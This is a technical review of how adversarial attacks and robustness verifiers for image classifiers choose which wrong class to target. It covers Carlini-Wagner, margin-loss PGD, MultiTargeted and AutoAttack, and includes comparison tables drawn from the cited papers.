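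| Training and network | Labels eliminated | Undecided units | All units | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, small convolutional | 6.57 | 121 | 4,804 | 3.5 |
| Certified, large convolutional | 6.87 | 312 | 48,064 | 46 |
| Adversarial, small convolutional | 3.14 | 546 | 4,804 | 136 |
| Adversarial, two layers of 200 | 4.77 | 55 | 400 | 3.7 |
| Certified by another method, one layer of 500 | 0.00 | 298 | 500 | 312 |

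Tjeng and colleagues note that the solver is faster when it can eliminate more labels and when fewer units are undecided. Tight bounds produce both, so the table can't show how much time each extra label adds by itself. A comparison within one design suggests it may not add much. For small certified networks trained and tested at larger budgets, the number of eliminated labels fell from 6.57 at 0.1 to 2.67 at 0.4, while the average time rose only from 3.5 to 5.1 seconds. But nearly half the images were vulnerable at 0.4, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds one adversarial example, which may have kept the average time down.

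For the first network in the table, computing bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds, and the main solve took only 0.08. The bounds on the hidden units don't depend on the target, so nine separate programs could share them. If each program took as long as the combined one, the nine would need about 32 seconds when each recomputes the bounds and about 4 seconds when they share them. On an easy network like this one, sharing the bounds matters far more than whether the rivals are in one program or nine. The balance could be different on a harder network, where branching takes most of the time. Tjeng's group does not time the two approaches against each other.

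### How current verifiers deal with the rivals

Robustness verifiers now compete every year on standard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and the rules for comparing them. Each problem file defines a counterexample. For a classifier, the definition lists one alternative for each other class, joined by "or".

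A valid counterexample or a correct proof of robustness earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an unfinished one earns nothing. A tool that rules out only 98 of 99 rivals therefore gets no credit. Declaring an image robust after checking only the runner-up would gain points on average only if the answer were right more than 93.75% of the time, assuming another tool exposed every error.

One of the benchmarks has 100 classes and another has 200, and both have a limit of 100 seconds per image. Checking the other classes one at a time would leave about one second for each in the first benchmark and half a second in the second, which is hardly enough to solve a new mixed-integer program for each class. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) calls alpha-beta-CROWN the state of the art.

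*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains the verifier's main method, which is to prove that a function $F$ is positive everywhere in a box of inputs. The verifier computes a linear function that lies below $F$ throughout the box and finds its minimum. If the minimum is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. To certify a label $y$, one can use each of the $K-1$ score differences $g_y - g_k$ as $F$, with the same bounds on the hidden units for every rival label $k$.

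Bounding the difference also eliminates more rivals than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose $g_y$ ranges from 3 to 5 within the budget and $g_k$ is always 1 lower. The separate bounds allow $g_k$ to reach 4 while $g_y$ is only 3, so $k$ stays on the list. But $g_y - g_k$ is always 1, so bounding the difference rules $k$ out.

Several of the tool descriptions in the competition report give an order for the methods, but none gives a rule for ordering the rival classes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, first runs a gradient attack, then computes quick bounds, and then optimizes the bounds. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, tries sample inputs before moving from rough approximations to exact analysis. Trying quick attacks first makes sense because one success ends the search, whichever class it reaches. If the image is robust, the order of the rivals matters much less, because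 the verifier has to rule out all of them.

Agate, an early-stage tool, combines all the subproblems of a specification into a single model, then runs an attack and a bounding method on it in parallel. It ranked last, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so the ranking is not evidence against combining the alternatives.

Exact attacks also have a problem with ties, because the smallest perturbation normally leaves two labels with equal scores, and rounding errors can then decide between them. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on this in 2026, so a counterexample must now lie within the allowed inputs with no tolerance. If its outputs miss the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organizers don't use that counterexample to overrule another tool's proof of robustness.

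## Carlini and Wagner: best, average and worst target

Carlini and Wagner use gradient descent, which can't directly impose the attacker's condition as constraints the way exact solvers do, so they turn the condition into a penalty and add it to the size of the perturbation. Their attack can't prove that an image is robust, but it works on ImageNet networks. In 2016 they used it to measure how much larger the perturbation has to be when the attacker aims at a harder class.

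### One maximum for K-1 constraints

For a target class $t$, their L2 attack solves

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2^2 + c\,f(x_0 + r), \qquad f(x) = \max\Big(\max_{j \ne t} g_j(x) - g_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $c$ is a positive weight and $\kappa$ sets how far the target must lead. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty $f$ is positive as long as some class outscores the target, and it vanishes once the target reaches the highest other score. After that, the attack gains nothing by raising the target further and only tries to shrink the perturbation. With $\kappa = 40$, it keeps pushing until the target leads by 40.

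As in the rule for assigning labels, the maximum folds K-1 comparisons into one, so this single number expresses all the dominance constraints. But only the strongest rival affects the gradient at any moment. If that rival is class $m$, then while the penalty is positive

$$\nabla f = \nabla g_m - \nabla g_t.$$

In the earlier four-class linear example, with A as the target, $y$ starts with the highest other score, so the penalty pushes the first pixel up, which raises A. When that pixel reaches 0.875, C overtakes $y$, and the penalty pushes both pixels down, which lowers C relative to A. With small steps, $y$ and C then alternate as the highest other score. The changes to the first pixel partly cancel while the second pixel keeps falling, and the attack reaches (1, -0.25), where A, C and $y$ tie. The quadratic program gave the same answer with all the constraints written out.

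In this example, any weight $c$ of at least 3 gives the exact solution, while a smaller one makes the attack stop before A catches up. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest weight that works. When they compared loss functions, they tried 20 weights for each target and ran 10,000 steps with each, so attacking all nine wrong classes took 1.8 million steps per image.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven penalties, including one that computes the same maximum from softmax probabilities instead of logits. On MNIST, the logit version always succeeded. The probability version reached the easiest class for 80% of images, a random class for 44% and the hardest class for 18%. They argue that similar losses fail because the gradient of a probability is tiny near the original image and much larger near the adversarial one, so no single weight suits the whole search.

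The average perturbation for the probability version was 4.55 for the easiest class, 3.22 for a random class and 2.93 for the hardest. Harder targets seem closer because the averages leave out failed attacks, so an average distance is hard to interpret without the success rate.

### The three protocols

Carlini and Wagner choose the target in three ways. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and keep the easiest, which is exhaustive targeting. In the average case, they attack one wrong class chosen at random. In the worst case, they attack every wrong class and keep the hardest.

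They report the results in three norms. The L0 norm, new here, counts the pixels that change, however much each one changes. These are the mean sizes for their own attacks, which succeeded on every image under every protocol:

| Norm and data | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
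| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L-infinity, ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| L0, MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L0, ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

In L2, a random target requires a perturbation 1.3 times as large as the easiest target does on MNIST, and 3 times as large on ImageNet. For the hardest target, the ratios are 1.9 on MNIST and about 7 on ImageNet. The choice of target matters less in L-infinity and far more in L0, where the hardest ImageNet target requires changing over 100 times as many pixels as the easiest. On MNIST, turning a 7 into a 6 was one of the few L2 attacks that visibly changed the image.

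The CIFAR-10 best-case average of 0.17 looks a little low. The network mislabeled about 20% of the images, and those need no change. If the average includes these zeros, the figure for correctly labeled images is about 0.21.

Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet figures are approximate. They say they sampled 100 random target classes per image for the best and worst cases to save time. A sample of that size contains the nearest of the 999 wrong classes only about 10% of the time. However, their ImageNet table labels its columns "Untargeted", "Average Case" and "Least Likely", which suggests that the first column came from an untargeted attack and the last from targeting the class with the lowest score, as in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Either way, the true gap between the easiest and hardest classes could well be wider than the table shows.

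None of the columns is for the runner-up label. Its mean L2 distance must lie between the best-case and worst-case means, so on MNIST an attacker who always chose the runner-up would overestimate the best-case mean by at most 91%. The paper's results can't show whether the actual error would be close to 91% or to zero.

Carlini and Wagner also ran DeepFool, whose mean perturbation was 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. Although DeepFool chose its target by the ratio rule, its mean perturbation on CIFAR-10 was larger than the 0.51 their attack needed for the hardest class, so the quality of the optimization mattered more than the target on that network.

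Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found gaps of a similar size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used three image collections with 10, 15 and 30 classes, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and measured the mean squared error needed to succeed on 90% of the images. When these errors are converted to L2 by taking square roots, the targeted attacks needed 1.5 to 2.0 times the untargeted distance on average over the target classes, and 1.7 to 2.5 times for the hardest class. The hardest class is a single class for the whole collection, so this worst case is milder than choosing the hardest class separately for each image.

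Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the extra perturbation needed to reach a fixed target vanishes as the number of pixels grows. The proof assumes that every label covers at least a fixed share of all possible images and that no class is too concentrated, but their measurements suggest that real image classes violate the second assumption. The average L2 ratio fell on two of the collections, from about 1.9 at the lowest resolution to 1.5 and 1.6 at the highest, but rose slightly on the third. In Carlini and Wagner's results, the gap is much wider on ImageNet than on MNIST, even though ImageNet photographs are larger. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes.

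### The margin loss

Carlini and Wagner's penalty fixes the target and lets its strongest opponent change. The margin loss reverses the roles:

$$L(x) = g_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} g_j(x).$$

The target is now whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and the loss always compares it with the original class $y$. The loss reaches 0 when condition (c) holds. An attacker can minimize it within a fixed budget or use its positive part as a penalty in place of $f$.

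On the first step, the leading wrong class is the runner-up. In the four-class example, the attack starts by raising the first pixel, which favors A. At 0.75, C overtakes A and becomes the target, although B, which never takes the lead, is nearer than either. Each step needs only one gradient, that of the difference between two scores, regardless of the number of classes. The margin loss is also common in attacks that use scores but not gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) attributes the strong untargeted results of one such attack, Square Attack, to this loss.

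### Are targeted attacks stronger or weaker?

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, write that targeted attacks are "much weaker". Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, ran both kinds and agreed with Kurakin's group.

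If every attack found the best possible perturbation, the definitions would settle the matter. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) treats every label except the original as the target set of an untargeted attack, so any targeted success is also an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner instead compare what attackers can do. An attacker who can produce any chosen label can try them all and keep the easiest, but being able to cause some wrong label doesn't let an attacker choose which one.

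The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, can look strong or weak on the same network depending on how the target class is chosen. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, it succeeded on 100% of images when they kept the easiest target, 42% with a random target and 0% with the hardest. On ImageNet, the figures were 100%, 2% and 0%.

The groups in the dispute also worked under very different conditions:

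| Source | Access to the network | Target | Limit on size | Confidence setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Full | Every class, or a random one | None | κ = 0 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, competition | None | One assigned class | L-infinity, 4/255 to 16/255 | None specified |
| Lindqvist | Full | One random class | None for Carlini and Wagner's attack, fixed for others | κ = 0 and 40 |

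The 2017 competition asked teams to fool classifiers that they could not inspect or query. In the targeted track, an attack scored only if the classifier gave the assigned label. The best team scored 0.40 in this track and 0.78 in the untargeted track. Some of this gap arises because a targeted attack must produce one specific label instead of any of 999, which was harder without access to the classifiers. One team reported that its targeted attacks generally worked on networks it knew but almost never produced the assigned label on others. Another found that randomly transforming the images during a targeted attack typically led to a wrong label other than the target, which would have earned points in the untargeted track.

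Kurakin and colleagues add that every targeted attack had a worst-case score of 0. In the competition, that score came from the defense against which an attack did worst. Lindqvist mistakenly takes it as evidence about Carlini and Wagner's worst case, which is the hardest target class.

Lindqvist's own test gave the attacker full access. These are the accuracies of an undefended CIFAR-10 network that labeled 84.3% of images correctly before the attacks:

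| Attack | One random target | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner L2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 46.4% | 17.6% |

The last two rows show the expected difference between aiming for a single target and accepting any wrong label. Both attacks have a fixed budget, which is often enough to reach the easiest class but not a randomly chosen one.

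The choice of target can't explain the first two rows. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no size limit, so a difficult target should lead to a larger perturbation rather than a failure, and they reached random targets on 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Lindqvist used 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, but Carlini and Wagner report that 1,000 were nearly always enough to get within 5% of the best result. With κ = 40, the network even became more accurate under attack. The targeted runs probably did not work as intended. The software may have treated the random label as the class to move away from, in which case most images would already have met the goal. Lindqvist measured only accuracy, not the size of the perturbations.

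Some earlier results from Kurakin's group point the other way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked an ImageNet network to which they had full access, counting any wrong label as a success. One attack only pushed down the original class, and the other aimed at the least likely class:

| Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy, no target | Accuracy, least likely class |
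|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

A perfect untargeted attack would do at least as well as a targeted one. The untargeted attack they used left almost as many images correctly labeled at a budget of 16 as at 4, so it was failing to find misclassifications that the budget allowed. Aiming for a specific class evidently helped the optimizer more than the restriction to one class hurt it, even though the class was probably a distant one.

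In a later evaluation guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye, Kurakin and colleagues advise researchers to use both targeted and untargeted attacks, say which kind they used, and report distances instead of success rates when an attack has no size limit. They also recommend taking the strongest attack separately for each image. Suppose that, within a given size limit, one image of a 9 can be turned only into a 4 and another only into a 7. Attacks aimed at the 4 and at the 7 each succeed on one of the two images, but taking the better attack for each image shows that both are vulnerable. Current evaluations often combine targeted and untargeted attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses AutoAttack, which includes both.

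## MultiTargeted: why following the leading wrong class can fail

Attackers usually minimize the margin loss with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_i))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj returns the nearest allowed image. For an L-infinity budget, Proj clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. A run can stop at a point that no small move improves, even though a better point exists elsewhere. Attackers therefore restart from new random points and keep the best result.

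PGD is still widely used. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes accuracy under a fixed number of PGD steps as a standard benchmark, but one sensitive to the attack's settings. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls PGD a canonical method and gives two typical losses: the margin loss and cross-entropy, which lowers the original class's log-probability.

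With the margin loss, every run targets whichever wrong class is currently ahead. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) proposes MultiTargeted, an attack that instead fixes one wrong class $t$ for each restart and minimizes $g_y - g_t$ throughout the run. The target changes from one restart to the next, so with ten classes and a budget of 180, each of the nine wrong classes gets 20 restarts. The attack thus covers every wrong class within a fixed budget, and it needs only the pairwise constraint because any wrong label counts as a success.

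### Three classes on a line

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear classifier that has a single input value and three classes, 0, 1 and 2, of which 0 is the original. They draw the example without numbers, but these fit it. Suppose the input can change by up to 1 in either direction, and that after a change of $r$ the two wrong classes trail class 0 by

$$\Delta_1 = 1.2 - r, \qquad \Delta_2 = 1.2 + 1.5r.$$

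At $r = 1$, class 1 still trails the original label by 0.2, while at $r = -1$, class 2 leads it by 0.3, so only class 2 can replace it.

The margin loss is the smaller of the two gaps. To the right of 0, this is the gap to class 1, which shrinks as $r$ grows. A run that starts there moves to $r = 1$ and stays there without changing the label. A run that starts to the left of 0 moves to $r = -1$ and succeeds. If the starting point is uniformly random, each run has a 50% chance of success, and at least one of two runs succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. MultiTargeted uses one run for each wrong class. The run for class 2 moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

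In a harder version, class 2 starts farther behind but gains quickly, and it leads class 1 only near the left end. Only about 13% of starting points then lead to class 2, so two ordinary restarts succeed 25% of the time and ten would succeed 76% of the time. Reaching 99% would take about 32 restarts, while MultiTargeted still needs two.

Gowal and colleagues also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where a successful attack existed, two restarts of ordinary PGD found one 96.16% of the time. They always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. With more classes, ordinary PGD also did worse when fewer of them were within reach. This is a problem for robustness tests, because a robust network leaves few wrong classes within reach.

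### When the method is guaranteed to work

If the scores are linear in the pixels, each gap $g_y - g_t$ is linear too. On a convex set, such as the images within an L-infinity budget, every local minimum of a linear function is a global minimum. One completed run for each of the K-1 wrong classes therefore finds that class's smallest gap, and the smallest of these gives the best possible attack. Gowal and colleagues use this argument to prove that MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack within K-1 restarts if the network is linear throughout the allowed set. The margin loss, by contrast, is the minimum of K-1 linear functions and can have a separate local minimum for each.

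Gowal and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear networks for which the reachable lists of scores form a convex set, but that condition isn't enough for the argument to hold. A score could rise and fall several times as one pixel brightens while its reachable values form a single interval, and a gradient attack could stop at one of the lower peaks. For networks that are far from linear, they expect no guarantee, and they construct cases where ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed than MultiTargeted.

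### The same number of gradient steps

Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same total number of steps, so that MultiTargeted would not gain an advantage by running more often. Each restart in the table below has 1,000 steps, and MultiTargeted divides its restarts equally among the nine wrong classes. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network | Restarts | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
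|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 180 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES training | 180 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, public network | 1,800 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues' own | 180 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, a smaller network of theirs | 180 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

They tuned ordinary PGD separately for each network and left MultiTargeted's settings fixed, so any bias in the comparison should favor ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted still broke 46 and 63 more of the 10,000 test images. One MultiTargeted restart per class was also stronger there than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

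The result was the opposite on the two larger MNIST networks. The 88.36% that took first place on an MNIST leaderboard came from an attack combining MultiTargeted with the margin loss, though the abstract credits MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted alone reached 88.43%, and ordinary PGD in the same paper did better than either.

Gowal and colleagues blame nonlinearity. They measured how much the score gradients vary around test images, and found that the CIFAR-10 networks and the smallest MNIST network behave more linearly than the larger MNIST networks. In a network with many local minima, varying the starting point can help more than varying the target. On their own larger MNIST network, MultiTargeted needed nine times as many restarts to get down to 92.05%, and was still slightly behind.

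With a budget of 16/255, MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on all three ImageNet networks tested, once it targeted at least the two highest-scoring wrong classes. Under ordinary PGD, a network with added noise-filtering layers looked more robust than the standard version of the same design, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal.

### 61.10% or 56.30%

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a way to train robust networks with unlabeled images, reports a larger gap. Its best CIFAR-10 network had 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but 56.30% under MultiTargeted with 200 steps and 20 restarts for each class.

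MultiTargeted had more compute in this comparison, up to 36,000 steps per image against 4,000 for ordinary PGD. But more restarts don't seem to help ordinary PGD much. Uesato and colleagues had also tried 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, or 100,000 steps in all, and found that slightly weaker than 20 restarts of 200 steps. When Gowal and colleagues compared the attacks at equal compute on CIFAR-10, they included a 106-layer network trained by this method. MultiTargeted was again stronger, and ordinary PGD hardly improved with more restarts. So most of the 4.8 points probably comes from the targets, but the exact share is unknown because Gowal and colleagues plot those accuracies without printing the numbers.

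The stronger attack also shrank the apparent benefit of the new training method. Under a simple 20-step attack, a 34-layer network trained with unlabeled images beat a TRADES network of the same design by 5.07 points (62.18% against 57.11%). Under MultiTargeted, its lead was 0.77 points (53.35% against 52.58%). The two attacks differ in more than their targets, but using only the weaker one would have overstated the improvement more than sixfold.

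Common checks on an attack can miss this kind of failure. On randomly chosen images, Uesato and colleagues found that PGD's restarts ended at nearly the same loss, and they took this as a sign that PGD had come close to the optimum. But restarts can also end at similar losses because they all move toward the same wrong class. In the harder one-dimensional example, 87% of runs end at the same wrong point. Uesato and colleagues also found that SPSA, an attack that doesn't use gradients, rarely beat PGD, but SPSA used the same margin loss and so could have moved toward the same class. For four images that only MultiTargeted broke, they plotted the loss and found that it was smooth but sloped away from the better solution over much of the allowed region.

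*MemLoss* (2025) applies a similar check to a CIFAR-10 network. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered its robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%, and the paper concludes that the attack is close to its full strength. But more steps can't correct a run heading for an unreachable class, so the small drop reveals little about the choice of target. The paper's separate evaluation with AutoAttack is better evidence.

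### From nine wrong classes to 999

With 200 steps and 20 restarts per class, MultiTargeted needs up to 36,000 steps for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 9 wrong classes, and almost 4 million for an ImageNet image, which has 999. If the attacker has only 180 restarts in total, most of the 999 classes get none.

Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong classes with the highest scores. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures how much such a shortlist weakens an attack. Its attack minimizes the same score difference, starts with the runner-up, and stops at the first success. The table compares shortlists with an attack on every wrong class. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

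| Data | Wrong classes | Top 3: successes kept | Top 3: time | Top 5: successes kept | Top 5: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 99.13% | 33.58% | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| SVHN | 9 | 98.78% | 33.33% | 99.67% | 55.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 99.49% | 3.11% | 99.82% | 5.07% |

A shortlist of targets saves the most time when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, attacking three targets keeps more than 99% of the successes from attacking every wrong class and takes about 3% of the time. The shortlist loses no more successes than it does with ten classes. But the comparison stops at 100 classes, so it doesn't show how many successes a shortlist would miss on ImageNet, where each image has 999 wrong classes.

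Even a very short attack can benefit from fixed targets. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 40 steps with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 48.45%. Taking ten larger steps toward each of the top three classes, at most 30 steps in total, reduced it to 47.02%.

Gao and colleagues rank the classes by their scores on the original image, but they also tried ranking them after a 20-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under a three-target attack from 48.23% to 47.92%, compared with 47.81% when all nine targets were used. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 23.92% to 23.57%, compared with 23.51% for nine targets. They call the improvement limited and recommend the original ranking because it requires no extra computation. But the new ranking closed about three quarters of the gap between three and nine targets on CIFAR-10, and more on CIFAR-100, so some of the targets missing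 from the original shortlist were classes that rose in the ranking only after the attack began changing the image.

### Losses that keep several classes in play

Other researchers have tried to get the benefit of many targets from a single run. Cross-entropy already does some of this. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(\nabla g_y - \nabla g_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Every wrong class contributes, and one that can gain quickly has a large gradient difference, so it can influence the direction before it takes the lead. The drawback is that the classes may pull in different directions.

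*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier that has three classes and two inputs. The margin loss moves toward class 2, whose boundary is 0.72 away, while cross-entropy moves toward class 3, whose boundary is only 0.50 away. With the printed weights, the stated budget of 0.4 is too small to reach either class. With a budget of 0.6, the margin loss fails and cross-entropy succeeds, as the paper describes.

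Their attack uses cross-entropy for the first half of a run and the margin loss for the second. They tested it on 25 robust networks with 100 steps and no restarts, and it beat either loss alone on every network. On average, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points more than the better single loss for each network on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet.

In another of their tests, alternating the margin loss with the difference of logits ratio, a rescaled version of it, gave almost no improvement over the margin loss alone. Both losses push up the same leading wrong class, so switching between them adds no new target. This suggests that the cross-entropy stage helps by involving the other classes, although cross-entropy and the margin loss also differ in other ways.

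The other test separates the effect of using two losses from the effect of the starting point. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, Antoniou and colleagues ran 50 steps with each loss, starting both runs from the original image, and counted the attack as successful if either run succeeded. On average, this was 0.77 points better than 100 steps with the better single loss. Starting the margin loss where cross-entropy had stopped raised the improvement to the full 1.05 points. So most of the gain came from using two losses, and the rest from giving the second one a better start.

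In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) explicitly aim for the effect of MultiTargeted without a separate run for each class. They use a margin loss computed from probabilities and add a reward for moving the whole list of probabilities away from its original values, which they reduce to zero over the run. This reward gives extra weight to classes whose probabilities have already changed a lot, so the attack can turn early toward a class whose probability changes quickly. With the same number of steps and step sizes, Antoniou and colleagues' attack with three alternating losses matched or beat this one on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks.

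A simpler change is to keep the margin loss but compute it from probabilities. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, minimize $p_y - p_{\max}$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the original class and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability among the wrong classes. While the original class is well ahead, the gradient also raises the scores of the other wrong classes. As the leading wrong class catches up, this effect fades and the attack concentrates on that class. With ordinary PGD, the new loss gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss and the difference of logits ratio on all 29 robust networks they tested. The improvement over the best of those three averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet and was usually much smaller on CIFAR-10.

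Carlini and Wagner had found that using probabilities weakened their attack, but they had fixed the target class and were attacking undefended networks. Gao and colleagues also fixed the target, but on an adversarially trained network, and plain scores again did slightly better, with 5,219 successes against 5,172 for probabilities. Probabilities may therefore help mainly when the target isn't fixed in advance.

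The full attack of Xie and colleagues adds a first stage that either raises the leading wrong class or lowers the original one. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on every network, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 3% of AutoAttack's time. They also paired it with each of 16 other attacks, and on the CIFAR-10 networks the best partner was always an attack with nine fixed targets. The pair lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.52 points more than their attack did alone. Xie and colleagues infer that attacks with fixed targets explore the most distinct directions. But those partners had 100 steps for each of nine targets, while the untargeted ones had 100 steps in total, so the extra computation could account for some of the advantage.

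Attackers can also diversify the starting points. Random changes to the pixels often leave the scores nearly the same, so Antoniou and colleagues' Output Diversified Initialization uses its first few steps to push the scores in a random direction. Different restarts then begin with different classes ahead. Adaptive AutoAttack, from 2022, replaces the random direction with one based on perturbations that have already succeeded. In the harder one-dimensional example, a start that first raised class 2's score would lead the margin loss to the left-hand side, where class 2 wins.

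## AutoAttack and MALT: which nine classes to attack

AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for testing robustness, targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores for each image, whatever the dataset. MALT, an attack from 2024, also targets nine classes but chooses them by DeepFool's ratio of score gap to gradient difference. Both then use the same gradient attack.

### AutoAttack's four components

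Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because so many published defenses had looked strong only under badly tuned attacks. It needs no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, for 100 steps
- APGD with a fixed target, for 100 steps toward each of nine classes
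- the fixed-target version of FAB, for 100 steps toward each of nine classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses scores but no gradients, for 5,000 queries

APGD is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size, which starts at twice the perturbation budget. It checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of the 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

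The targeted runs minimize a form of the difference of logits ratio. Write $g_{(1)}$, $g_{(3)}$ and $g_{(4)}$ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores on the current image. For a target $t$, the loss is

$$\frac{g_y - g_t}{g_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_{(3)} + g_{(4)}\right)}.$$

The numerator is the loss that MultiTargeted uses. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores, as FAB's ratio does. The untargeted version of the loss divides by $g_{(1)} - g_{(3)}$ instead, which would not work for every target. If $y$ had the highest score and the target the third-highest, the numerator and denominator would be equal, so the loss would stay at 1 with a gradient of zero. Including the fourth score in the denominator avoids this.

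AutoAttack ranks the wrong classes once, by their scores on the original image, and targets the top nine. These are all of the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, 9.1% of them on CIFAR-100 and 0.9% on ImageNet. Because the number of targets is fixed, the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of classes.

To justify the fixed targets, Croce and Hein compared nine targeted APGD runs with five untargeted runs from random starting points, using the difference of logits ratio in both. The targeted runs were stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points, but weaker on six of nine for MNIST. The targeted attack had 900 steps and the untargeted one had 500. The extra steps probably explain little of the difference, because Gowal and colleagues had found a similar contrast between CIFAR-10 and MNIST with equal numbers of steps.

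On Uesato and colleagues' best network, targeted APGD reached 56.27% with at most 900 steps per image. MultiTargeted had used up to 36,000 steps for almost the same result.

These are the robust accuracies that each component leaves on five of the networks, in percent:

| Network | APGD, untargeted | APGD, nine targets | FAB, nine targets | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues | 60.17 | 56.27 | 56.81 | 66.37 | 56.03 |
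| CIFAR-10, keeps only the strongest signals | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained on other data | 33.02 | 28.48 | 28.74 | 34.26 | 28.42 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |

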